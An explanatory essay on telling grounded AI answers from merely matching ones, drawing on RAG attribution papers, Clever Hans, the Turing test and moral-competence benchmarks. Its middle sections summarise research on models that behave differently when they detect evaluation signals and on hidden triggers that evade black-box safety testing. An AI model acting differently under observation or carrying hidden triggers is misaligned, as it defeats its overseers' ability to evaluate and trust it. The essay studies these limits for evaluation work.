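# Telling grounded AI answers from answers that only match

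## What separates a grounded answer from one that only matches

Researchers and companies usually test AI language models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a reference answer or marking guide, and a model's score is the share of questions it gets right. The score measures the content of the answers, but readers often also want to know whether a model that described an X-ray used the X-ray, or whether a model that quoted a contract clause took it from the contract. Checking the answers against a key can't establish either. Researchers who work on document retrieval, image understanding, reasoning and models' reports about themselves have all run into this problem, often under different names.

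Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and receives a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". It answers "Berlin" and cites the document. One system could do this by reading the answer in the document. Another could recall the answer from its training, then look for a document that agrees and cite it. The answer and the citation are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell the two systems apart from that output. This example comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* by Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), a paper on systems that retrieve documents before they answer. Editing the document could reveal the difference. If "Berlin" is changed to "Bonn", the first system will answer "Bonn" if it still relies on the document, while the second will still answer "Berlin" and either drop the citation or attach one that no longer fits.

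*Content-only scoring* marks an answer solely by whether it agrees with a reference answer or a rubric. An answer that agrees is a *matching* answer, whatever produced it. The *basis* of an answer is what produced it: the input the model used, the reasoning it followed, the memory it recalled or the internal state it reported. An answer is *grounded* when it depends, in the right way, on the evidence, reasoning or state it is supposed to rest on. It *merely matches* when the content is right but that dependence is missing. Both Berlin systems give matching answers, but only the first gives a grounded one. A model that answers "Bonn" because of a misprint in the document it read has also given a grounded answer, though a benchmark will mark it wrong.

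Two more terms describe the link between a claim and a source, and the literature uses both loosely. A claim is *supported* when some source agrees with it, whether or not the model used that source. A citation, an explanation or a piece of written reasoning is *faithful* when it states the real basis for the answer. The recalled "Berlin" is therefore a supported claim with an unfaithful citation. Many automatic checks test only support. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a paper on training models to write long answers from documents, includes a check that gives a second model the source document and a single statement and asks whether the document fully supports the statement, yes or no. This is a sensible way to catch invented claims, but both Berlin systems would pass it. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that groups can run on their own machines, uses the name "faithfulness"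 for a support score, the fraction of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports.

### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Philosophers drew this distinction for human beliefs well before anyone needed it for machines. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, describes it as the difference between having reasons for believing and believing for reasons. A juror may have sound evidence of guilt but convict out of prejudice. Her belief then lacks the *epistemic basing relation* to that evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, this relation holds between a reason and a belief only if the person holds the belief for that reason. On most accounts, the reason must cause the belief, but causes can work in irrelevant ways. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, is so rattled that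 he spills his tea, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing her helped cause the belief but is not evidence for it. The document edit is close to a rival account, which Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, calls dispositional. On that account, a belief rests on a reason if the person would revise or drop the belief on losing the reason.

Plantinga's tea example shows why the definition of a grounded answer includes the words "in the right way". The second document in the Berlin example says only that Berlin has the best night-life. A model that knew nothing about Germany might answer "Berlin" because the text mentions no other city. If the document said "Hamburg" instead, the answer would change too. The answer therefore depends on the document, even though the document gives no evidence about which city is the capital.

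Philosophers disagree about whether reasons that a person finds after forming a belief can turn it into knowledge. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes in a client's innocence because the cards say so, and who then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. He recognises that the argument is good, but only the cards can overcome his wish to believe the opposite. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman thought it could not, if the lawyer held the belief only because of the cards. A model that recalls "Berlin" and then finds a good document is in much the same position as the lawyer, and anyone who tests it by editing the document has taken Goldman's side. That seems the better choice for evaluation, since people want to know how the answer would change if the evidence did. It also avoids the question of whether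 a model has beliefs. *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) touches on the separate "symbol grounding" question of whether words mean anything to a machine, through the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad.

### Clever Hans

The best-known early example of answers that only match comes from a horse named Hans. In Berlin in 1904, he answered sums, read words and named dates by tapping a hoof, and a commission of experts found no trick. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to think. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing that belief by asking questions whose answers nobody present knew. Hans failed these trials, which Pfungst alternated with ordinary ones so that no one could blame the failures on tiredness.

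Hans tapped the numeral on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when Hans alone could see it. For addition, von Osten whispered one number to the horse and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders, and the horse was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of those in which he could not.

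That showed that Hans needed to see something, and Pfungst found out what it was by watching the questioners. They leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the right count, which stopped it. Most had no idea they were doing it. Pfungst confirmed the finding by getting Hans to give wrong answers. When he asked for three plus four and stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped fourteen times.

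Withholding evidence works as a test only if the evidence is really gone. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders nearly hid the effect. In 39 of 108 trials, Pfungst could not be sure whether Hans had peered round the edge, and Hans got 72% of those trials right. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans needed no visual cue.

Both of Pfungst's methods have counterparts in work on language models. A *blind baseline* is the score a system gets without the evidence the test is meant to require. A *counterfactual test* changes one thing and compares the system's response with the one expected from a grounded answer.

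### When two bases would each have been enough

Hans was an easy subject in one respect, because he had only one source of answers and his score collapsed when he lost it. A language model given a document about Berlin has both the document and its memory, and either would have produced the answer on its own. This is called *overdetermination*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a five-legged table that would stand on its four corner legs alone or on its centre leg alone. The table still stands if the centre leg is sawn off, but that does not prove that the leg was carrying no weight.

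| The document | System that only reads | System that only recalls | System that can do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains "Berlin" | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |
| is absent | no answer, or a guess | Berlin | Berlin |
| contains "Bonn" instead | Bonn | Berlin | Bonn or Berlin |

If the model gives the same answer after the document is removed, it did not need the document, though it may still have used it. Editing the document gives more information because it makes the document conflict with the model's memory. But this test can also be inconclusive, since a model might read an odd claim about Bonn, distrust it, and answer from memory. Wallat and colleagues allow for this. On their account, if the cited document is edited, a model whose citation was faithful should either change its statement or reach the same statement in another way, such as from other evidence or its memory. Someone who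 sees only the output cannot observe how the model reached the same statement.

Overdetermination makes it harder for tools to trace an answer to its source. "Context attribution" methods score each passage of the input for its contribution to the answer, mostly by removing or altering passages and recording how the response changes. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that a passage can support the answer and still score close to zero because the model already contains that information. In their example, a manual page for pandas, a Python library for handling data, correctly lists a command as available in version 1.x. The model may have learned this in training, which would make the page look irrelevant.

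They also compared how four such methods ranked passages before and after training put the same knowledge into the model. A method that tracked each passage's contribution should give similar rankings both times. For one model, Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical order. Some of that disagreement may have other causes, because training can change more in a model than the facts it knows. Even so, a low score from these methods is weak evidence that a passage played no part.

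A tester who can run a model on each input separately can easily sort the cases. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, compares the answer from each input alone with the answer from the two together. If only one input reproduces the joint answer, that input counts as decisive. If each does so alone, the answer is overdetermined, because either input was enough. If neither does, the model needed both. The rule identifies which inputs would have been enough, but in the overdetermined case it doesn't show which one the model used.

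Knowing what was in the training data also does not show whether a model took its answer from the prompt or recalled it from training. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) notes that a model can still read a familiar document from the prompt, and that an unfamiliar document can resemble training text closely enough to trigger recall.

### Inputs, reasoning and internal states

The simplest basis for an answer is a supplied input, such as a document, image or table, because a tester can remove it. A line of reasoning is harder to remove. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to reach a correct answer: reproducing memorised text, following learned associations, and searching through intermediate steps until a connection appears. One widely used exam includes a question about the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof.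 A model that has memorised the phrase "appeal to ignorance" can answer without working anything out. Another benchmark includes a question about where Sammy should go if he wants to be where the people are. A model can choose the right option just by associating "people" with "populated areas".

The same question can also call for different things from different models. After three school mathematics problems, a model may still need to reason to solve the fourth, but after ten thousand it may only need to complete a pattern. Final-answer accuracy is the same in both cases, so Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to examine the steps. Evaluators usually look for these in the *chain of thought*, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Together with tool calls and logs, it forms *process evidence*, the record of how a system reached its answer. But a written argument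 can be valid even if the model didn't use it to reach the answer, so Nwadike and colleagues treat validity and faithfulness as separate targets.

The third case is a model's report about itself. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gives a model a question along with outside information that points to some answer, then has it state which pieces of information it relied on. The model can leave out a piece that influenced its answer (an omission) or name one that did not (a false attribution). A model that always claims influence, or never does, gets a summary score of 0.50, the same as one that guesses.

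The paper calls a report faithful when the claimed influence equals the actual influence. "Accurate" is a safer word, because such a report can match the facts without being grounded in them, just as "Berlin" can. A model could learn that hints of a certain kind usually sway it and report accordingly, without anything in the report depending on what happened this time.

When reports of this kind have no document to edit, researchers turn to *internal evidence*. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what else changes. Inside a model, researchers can change the *activations*, which are the numbers the network computes at each layer while it processes an input, or the *weights*, which are the numbers fixed by training. Behavioural evidence is limited because two different systems can be *behaviourally equivalent* for an evaluation, meaning that they give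 the same distribution of outputs on everything the evaluator observes. Philosophers have even imagined a giant lookup table that converses like a person.

### When the difference matters

The difference matters most when conditions change. Version 2 of pandas removed the command in the manual example, so a programmer who supplies the new manual needs a model that answers from it. A model that answers from memory will have scored just as well on the old version but will now produce code that fails. *MemoReason* (2026) tested a related change by replacing familiar names in documents with fictitious ones, and performance fell. When the models failed, they rarely gave the answer that was true of the original names, which suggests that they had not simply been reciting remembered facts. Familiarity seems to have helped them reason over the text, so their answers probably depended on both reading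 and memory.

The document is not always the better basis for an answer. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model is substantially more likely to make an error when it draws on the wrong source, particularly when a misleading document overrides the model's own knowledge.

The difference also matters when people rely on an answer's stated basis. Most readers check a few citations and trust the rest, and that trust assumes that the citations show where the answers came from. A reader who finds a claim on the cited page has what she needs for that claim, however the citation came about, but not for the claims she hasn't checked. Wallat and colleagues single out law and medicine, where the documents are so complex that even checking support is difficult, and where misplaced trust can do serious harm.

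Sometimes nobody can check the answer, as when a model summarizes records that no one else will read or claims that a hint did not sway it. Because there is no reference to match, confidence has to come from evidence about how the system produces such answers.

For other purposes, the basis of an answer doesn't matter. In the *MuninAI* tests, a version of the system with no documents still answered between 34% and 41% of the questions correctly, and all of those answers count for someone who only wants right answers to more questions of that kind. Similarly, from Hans's record, one could expect him to get nearly everything right with a practised questioner who knew the answer and stood close by. His accuracy fell sharply once the questioner stood more than three and a half metres away, and beyond four and a half metres he got nothing right.

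## What theory says identical outputs can prove

Pfungst could settle the question about Hans because his two explanations predicted different answers when Hans couldn't see the questioner. Philosophers and computer scientists have asked what we could conclude if two explanations always predicted the same answers. Their arguments show the limits of what content-only scoring can prove, and why some test questions are much more informative than others.

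### Turing's test and Block's table

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing wanted to avoid defining thought, but as Shieber (2007) notes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, he treated passing the test as sufficient for intelligence, though not necessary. The judge sees only the messages, so two machines that send the same messages get the same result, whatever happens inside them. Konigsberg therefore reads the proposal as a theory of evidence in which only behaviour counts.

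In 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not call a machine the equal of a brain until it could write a sonnet prompted by emotions it felt. Turing answered that nobody can check other people's inner states either. Konigsberg objects that people have much more than behaviour to go on when they judge each other, whereas with a machine they have only its messages. Someone who complains of pain, for example, has a nervous system like the listener's and learned what pain was as a child.

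The philosopher Ned Block published a more damaging objection in 1981. He imagined a table that lists a sensible next reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour. A machine that only looked up replies in this table would pass any test of up to an hour, but it would be no more intelligent than a teletype that prints a person's messages.

A machine using Block's table would be harder to detect than a system that recalls "Berlin". The table has an entry for every document a tester could supply, including the one that says "Bonn", so the machine would also pass a test that edits the document. In principle, then, neither counterfactual tests nor ordinary questions can prove that an answer is grounded.

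Some philosophers argue that the table could be intelligent. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) rules out tables that people write by acting out the replies, because the intelligence would then belong to those people. The table could instead be an optimised version of a program that models a human mind, and anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. Whether or not the table is intelligent, correct behaviour across a whole range of inputs does not determine how a system produces it, and that is the point that matters for grounding.

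### Why nobody could build the table

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that it could not physically exist. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute at about 5 bits of information per word, or roughly 17 bits a second. Each extra second of conversation therefore multiplies the number of conversations in the table by about 100,000. Even if the universe could store one bit in every cube one Planck length wide (about 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale of the smallest meaningful distances in physics), the table would run out of room after about 37 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times as old would add less than a second.

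Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortened the estimate by including the time signals need to cross the machine. A bigger table holds more conversations but takes longer to search, and at the best size the machine could keep up a conversation for about 27 seconds. With a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine with a radius of one mile would last 5.6 seconds.

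Anyone who passes a long test must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Shieber compares this kind of evidence to an *interactive proof*, a method from computer science in which a prover convinces a verifier by answering randomly chosen questions. Suppose the prover claims that two large networks of points and lines differ in more than their labels. The verifier secretly picks one, relabels its points at random and asks the prover which network it was. If the networks do differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they don't, the prover can only guess, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

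The same reasoning can support a claim about general ability. Suppose a system can answer fewer than half of all possible questions of some kind, and a tester asks it 100 random questions of that kind. By Shieber's calculation, the chance that the system gets more than 75 right is at most about 1 in 500. With 1,000 questions, the chance that it gets more than 750 right is at most about 1 in 10²⁷.

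These figures apply only if the tester draws questions at random from everything the claim covers. A published benchmark is a fixed list, and its answers take up very little space. The answer key to 1,000 four-option questions needs only 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, if the questions come in a known order. Shieber's argument about size therefore cannot rule out that a system has memorised a benchmark.

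Shieber's argument doesn't rule out shortcuts. The horse Clever Hans could answer any sum, provided the questioner knew the total, using a single rule about when to stop tapping. A compact rule can cover as many questions as real understanding does and still rely on the wrong cue. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and allows that another argument against the Turing test might succeed.

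Passing a test is also stronger evidence of ability when the system wasn't designed to pass it. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical program that engineers build to track rats across a city and that unexpectedly passes a Turing test. The engineers could reasonably conclude that it had broad abilities, since nobody had prepared it for the test. They would have much less reason to conclude this about a program designed to pass. Konigsberg raises a related worry about language models, which developers train partly on human ratings. Raters prefer answers that seem thoughtful, so this training rewards the appearance of thought whether or not any thought produced it.

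### What response times can reveal

Konigsberg argues that modern benchmarks inherited Turing's theory of evidence. Earlier researchers drew modest conclusions from test results. In the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theory Machine proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, which Newell and Simon treated as evidence that it could prove theorems. Language models can take tests in almost any subject, and people now cite high scores on reasoning benchmarks as evidence that a model reasons.

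Konigsberg concludes that better benchmarks can't solve the problem, because no evaluation based only on inputs and outputs can show which mechanism produced the answer.

His own main example suggests this conclusion is too strong. In 1971, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings of three-dimensional block structures and asked whether each pair showed the same object at different angles or mirror images. Response time rose linearly with the angle between the structures, by about one second for every 60 degrees. This held whether the rotation was in the plane of the picture or in depth. People seemed to be turning one object in their minds until it lined up with the other. If they had been comparing lists of features, there would have been no obvious reason for the angle to matter.

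The experimenters' evidence was all behavioural, but it was richer than a record of right and wrong answers, which would have missed the effect. Konigsberg recognises this, and says that psychologists kept using behavioural evidence but gave up the idea that it was always enough. His argument is strong against scores that count correct answers, but much weaker against behavioural tests in general. He describes adding an irrelevant sentence to a maths problem as a step outside the behavioural framework, yet that test also compares inputs with outputs.

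Another of his examples shows how behaviour can separate several theories at once. In 1960, George Sperling flashed a grid of letters, typically three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds. People could usually recall only four or five of the letters. Sperling suspected that they briefly remembered all of them but forgot most while reporting the rest, so he played a tone after the flash to tell people which row to report.

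People could report nearly the whole row when the tone came at once, and did worse as the delay grew, as we would expect if they had a brief memory store that faded rapidly. The tone would not have helped at any delay if there were no such store, and would have helped at every delay if the store were permanent.

Even simple right-or-wrong marking can reveal how an answer was produced if the question is well chosen. In 1958, Jean Berko showed children a picture of an invented creature called a "wug" and then a picture of two. The children said "wugs". They could not have memorised a word they had never heard, so they must have applied a rule.

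In 1978, the psychologist John Anderson argued that some models of mental imagery differ in structure but predict exactly the same behaviour, including response times. Psychologists disagreed at the time about whether people store images as something like pictures or something like written descriptions. A picture that turns gradually would explain Shepard and Metzler's straight line, but so would a description whose stated angle changes a few degrees at a time, because a larger turn would take more steps. The response times are good evidence for a gradual process, but they don't show what form the image takes.

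That limit is usually acceptable when checking whether an answer is grounded. The check has to establish whether the answer depended on the document, and this is often possible without knowing how the model represents the document internally.

### Systems that agree throughout a test

Anderson's point was about pairs of models that would agree in every possible experiment. In practice, testers more often face systems that agree on everything in the test but differ elsewhere. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes this situation formally. The paper is about alignment, meaning whether a system follows the aims and rules people intend, but its argument applies equally well to grounding.

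The account starts with an *evaluation regime*, a finite test procedure that lets the tester observe only a finite set of exchanges. A hypothesis about the system specifies how it would behave in every possible exchange, including those outside the test. For two hypotheses, θ and θ′, behavioural equivalence then means that every possible set of test results D has the same probability under both:

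P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)

The hypotheses that are equivalent to the true one form its *indistinguishability set*. Test results can narrow the possibilities down to this set but no further. Repeating a test doesn't help, because every hypothesis in the set predicts the same results.

In a toy example, simulated agents cross a grid containing deadly lava, and different agents take safe routes for different reasons. In each of 1,000 test layouts, visible guardrails surround a bridge. One agent avoids the lava, and another relies on the guardrails. A third checks for guardrails, takes the safe path when there are plenty, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. By design, all three behave safely in the test. Their behaviour differs only in later layouts, where guardrails are present half the time. Only the agent that avoids the lava has a grounded reason for its safe route.

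The guardrails are an example of what Santos-Grueiro calls an evaluation-awareness signal, which is anything the system can observe that correlates with being tested. A regular feature of how testers write prompts would be enough, even if the system didn't recognise the test.

His theorem assumes that the tester observes only a finite set of exchanges, that the possible systems include some whose behaviour depends on the signal, and that at least two hypotheses agree on all the tested exchanges but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no analysis of the test results can separate those two hypotheses better than chance.

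The probability of any exchange depends on the tester's inputs, the signal and the system's replies. The inputs and the signal have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, and so do the replies, because the hypotheses agree throughout the test. Every possible set of results therefore has the same probability under both.

The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, that the two systems behave identically throughout a test. This almost implies that the test can't separate them, even if neither system responds to signs of testing. But such pairs are more plausible if systems can respond to those signs, because a system might then answer the same question differently in a test and in ordinary use. Otherwise, a tester could hope to expose a difference by asking the questions that users ask. Santos-Grueiro also trained a language model whose behaviour depended on signs of evaluation,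 which shows that such systems are possible but not that they are common.

He also derives a limit on how far behaviour can change between testing and use. Let I be the amount of information that the system's observations carry about whether it is in a test. The probability of any kind of response can then differ between the two settings by at most √(2I). If I is 0.02, for example, the difference is at most 20 percentage points, and if I is zero, there can be no difference. Testers can therefore reduce the possible difference by making tests look like ordinary use.

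However, this limit concerns how a system behaves, not what it bases its answers on. The two Berlin systems would behave alike in both settings as long as every document agreed with what the second one remembered. Santos-Grueiro suggests adding evidence from inside the model, but notes that linking internal features to reliable behaviour is still an open problem.

### How rare failures escape a tester

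A difference between two systems may fall within the range of a test but come up too rarely for anyone to notice. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how much a tester can miss in this way when a system behaves exactly like a safe one except on trigger inputs that are rare in testing but common in use. For instance, a self-driving car might meet very little snow in its tests and then go to a buyer who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

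Suppose one test question in 1,000 is a trigger and the tester draws questions at random. The tester will need 1,000 questions on average to reach the first trigger, about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. Until a trigger comes up, the safe and unsafe systems produce the same results.

This puts a minimum on the tester's error. Let ε be the share of triggers in the test and δ their share in actual use, let L be the extra harm on a trigger input, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let m be the number of test questions. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the risk in use, its average error for at least one of the two systems will be no smaller than:

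(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

If half of all inputs in actual use are triggers and every trigger causes complete failure, the minimum error after 100 questions is about 11 percentage points.

Srivastava shows that choosing each question in light of the earlier answers needn't help a tester, because someone could scatter the triggers so that every question has the same small chance of hitting one. But triggers scattered like this are just as rare in actual use, so the guaranteed error is tiny, at most 0.025 percentage points with one trigger per 1,000 inputs. To make triggers common in use and still practically impossible to find in testing, Srivastava has to assume a cryptographic secret that the tester doesn't have.

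These results concern the worst models that someone could construct, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models contain hidden triggers. This distinction is important for grounding because testers usually know what else an answer is likely to rest on, such as the model's memory. Documents that contradict a model's memory may be very rare in a benchmark, but a tester who suspects recall can write one in a minute, so every test question can be designed to show whether the model relies on the document or its memory. The worst-case results are more worrying when a tester has no idea what else the answers might rest on.

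### How much each answer proves

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. Here, it is the probability of the result if the system is grounded, divided by the probability of the same result if it is not. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is grounded by this ratio gives the new odds. The numbers below are invented for illustration. They assume that the items are independent, meaning that once the tester knows whether the system is grounded, success on one item does not change the probability of success on another.

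| Type of item | Grounded system is right | Ungrounded system is right | A right answer multiplies the odds by | A wrong answer multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary item, strong rival | 80% | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary item, weak rival | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.33 |
| Altered item | 90% | 5% | 18 | 0.11 |

When the ungrounded system is right as often as the grounded one on every item, the likelihood ratio for each answer is 1, and the product of the ratios is still 1 after 10,000 answers. A larger benchmark would measure accuracy more precisely, but it would give the tester no more information about the basis of the answers.

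Ordinary items provide some evidence when the rival is weaker. If the rival is right only 40% of the time, each right answer doubles the odds that the system is grounded, and each wrong answer divides them by three. How strongly a benchmark score supports grounding therefore depends on how well a system could score without the right basis, which a blind baseline is meant to estimate.

One altered test item can provide as much evidence as many ordinary ones. Suppose the item is an edited document, and an answer counts as correct if it follows the edited text. If 90% of grounded systems and 5% of ungrounded ones answer correctly, each correct answer multiplies the odds that a system is grounded by 18. A tester who began at 9 to 1 against grounding would reach 2 to 1 in favour after one correct answer, and 36 to 1 after two.

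That second step depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that 5% of ungrounded systems have a trick that works on every altered item, while the other 95% always fail. Two successes would then multiply the original odds by about 16, compared with 324 if the items were independent. The second success would add nothing, because any ungrounded system that passed the first item would also pass the second. To learn more, the tester would have to change the document in a way that defeats the trick.

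The calculation also compares a grounded system only with the rival the tester had in mind. A model that names whichever city appears in the document would pass the altered item too. To expose it, the tester could supply a document that mentions Bonn only for its nightlife and tell the model to answer from the document alone. A grounded system should then reply that the document doesn't name the capital.

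## What published benchmarks check

Whether a benchmark can reveal the basis of an answer depends on its questions and scoring. Two research teams have surveyed published benchmarks with both in mind, one covering language-model benchmarks in general and the other tests of moral judgement.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) conducted a general survey of whether language model benchmarks have *construct validity*, meaning that a score is good evidence about the ability the benchmark claims to measure. They started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers checked those by hand and kept 445.

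One reviewer answered questions about each article, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the evidence for its claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into fixed categories. The team repeated the review for 46 randomly chosen articles. Agreement between the two reviews averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the survey's percentages are approximate.

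Exact matching, which gives credit only when an answer is the same as the reference, appeared in 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the only scoring method in 40.7%. Language models judged answers in 17.1%, and people rated them in 13.0%.

A benchmark that uses exact matching can still test the basis of an answer. For example, a tester could mark replies to the edited Berlin document against the reference answer "Bonn". But the questions have to separate a grounded system from one whose answers only match, and the survey covers this less. In the survey, 53.4% of articles gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to, but this could be as simple as pointing out that the tasks came from real coding work. Realistic tasks make a benchmark more relevant, but they don't show how a model solves them. The survey's main results do not include a count of benchmarks that tested the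 process behind the answers.

Bean and colleagues say that for many abilities the process matters as much as the answer. Their example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems meant to measure multi-step reasoning. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models scored significantly lower, probably because the original problems were in their training data. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers keep some questions private and test separately for any background knowledge a task requires. Their sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it may not represent the tests that AI developers use most.

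### Scoring moral verdicts

Moral judgement is a clear example of where the basis of an answer matters. If a model helps decide who should receive an organ transplant, a hospital will want to know whether the model based its recommendation on medical need or on some irrelevant detail in the patient's file.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. They searched academic databases, used AI search tools to find more papers, and had two people screen the results with help from Claude and ChatGPT. They then followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers, which took six rounds. A paper could fall into more than one category, so their counts overlap.

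| What the paper did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Scored the model's verdicts | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference | 52 |
| Asked the model to justify its verdicts | 33 |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Rated the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Tested whether the model weighed morally relevant features | 23 |
| Tested whether the justifications really grounded the verdicts | 0 |

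The zero in the last row is the most important figure for grounding. Many of these researchers looked beyond the verdict to the justification, but they judged it only by what it said. That is still content-only scoring, because even an excellent argument may have played no part in the verdict.

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) took this kind of scoring further by marking models' moral reasoning against detailed rubrics written by people. According to *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, a blog post on the results, models averaged 77.5% on avoiding harmful recommendations but only 41.5% on weighing competing considerations. These scores help locate weaknesses in what models write, but they don't show whether a model's verdict depended on its written reasoning.

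Consistency checks give some evidence of what a verdict is based on. If a model's verdict changes when a tester rewords a question without changing anything morally important, something other than the moral facts must have influenced at least one of its answers. But a model may also give consistent verdicts by relying on the same wrong thing every time.

Comparing verdicts with a reference is also a problem in ethics because reasonable people often disagree about hard cases. A model could weigh every relevant consideration and still lose marks for disagreeing with the majority of paid online raters. Snoswell and colleagues would prefer to check whether a verdict is one that reasonable people could accept, which only 10 of the 69 papers did.

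### The facsimile problem

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues), published in *Nature* in February 2026, calls this difficulty the *facsimile problem*, meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, explained the underlying distinction to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Moral *performance* means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral *competence* means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

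May says that language models have essentially memorised the internet, including experts' moral test questions and the commentary on them. A model that gives the accepted answer to a famous dilemma may be repeating what it has read. Haas and colleagues therefore call for two kinds of evaluation, adversarial and confirmatory.

An adversarial test uses a case in which imitation is likely to fail. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination that makes a man both father and half-brother to a child, as could happen if he and his partner used sperm from his own father. The case looks a little like incest, so a model that relies on surface resemblance might give incest as an objection, even though no relatives have had sex. A model that responds to the details should give other concerns, such as possible effects on the child.

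A confirmatory test looks for positive evidence that a model bases its answers on the right considerations. The paper's proposal to vary the details of a scenario could provide such evidence. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but most people would excuse a lie that protects a surprise party. Whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model should change its verdict for the party and keep it when only the day changes. Getting both right across many scenarios would be much better evidence than a high score on the original questions, because a memorised verdict would not change with the facts. It still wouldn't be proof, because there are formal limits on what a system's conduct can reveal about its values.

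The way a question is asked can also distort these comparisons. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave different, sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Testers therefore need to repeat each scenario in several formats before they attribute a changed verdict to a changed fact.

### Finding what matters in a scene

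Nearly all the scenarios that Snoswell and two colleagues reviewed came with the morally important facts already picked out. By their count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find the relevant details. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), whose team included Snoswell and both of those colleagues, tested what happens when the facts are not picked out in advance.

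One study began with 12 scenarios from published datasets. In one, a technology reviewer finds that a company's new product is poor and may harm users, and must choose between criticising it publicly and protecting her relationship with the company. Almost every detail bears on the decision. Six models and a group of volunteers listed the features that mattered, weighted them, gave reasons, recommended an action and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses and chose the better one on each of these five points.

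For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues adapted 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection, removing morally loaded words and leaving in irrelevant details. In one, printed in full in an earlier version of the paper, a cat-rescue volunteer called Ethan visits a family that wants to adopt a cat. The story mentions recent rain, a passing train and Ethan's height. It also mentions three thin children in worn clothes who try to hug him, and a boss who tells him to keep quiet about what he saw. The story never names child neglect, so a reader has to notice the possibility.

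The table gives estimates of how often assessors would prefer each model's choice of relevant features to the human one. The percentages were converted from the paper's log-odds, and "no clear difference" means the result was not statistically significant.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
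| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

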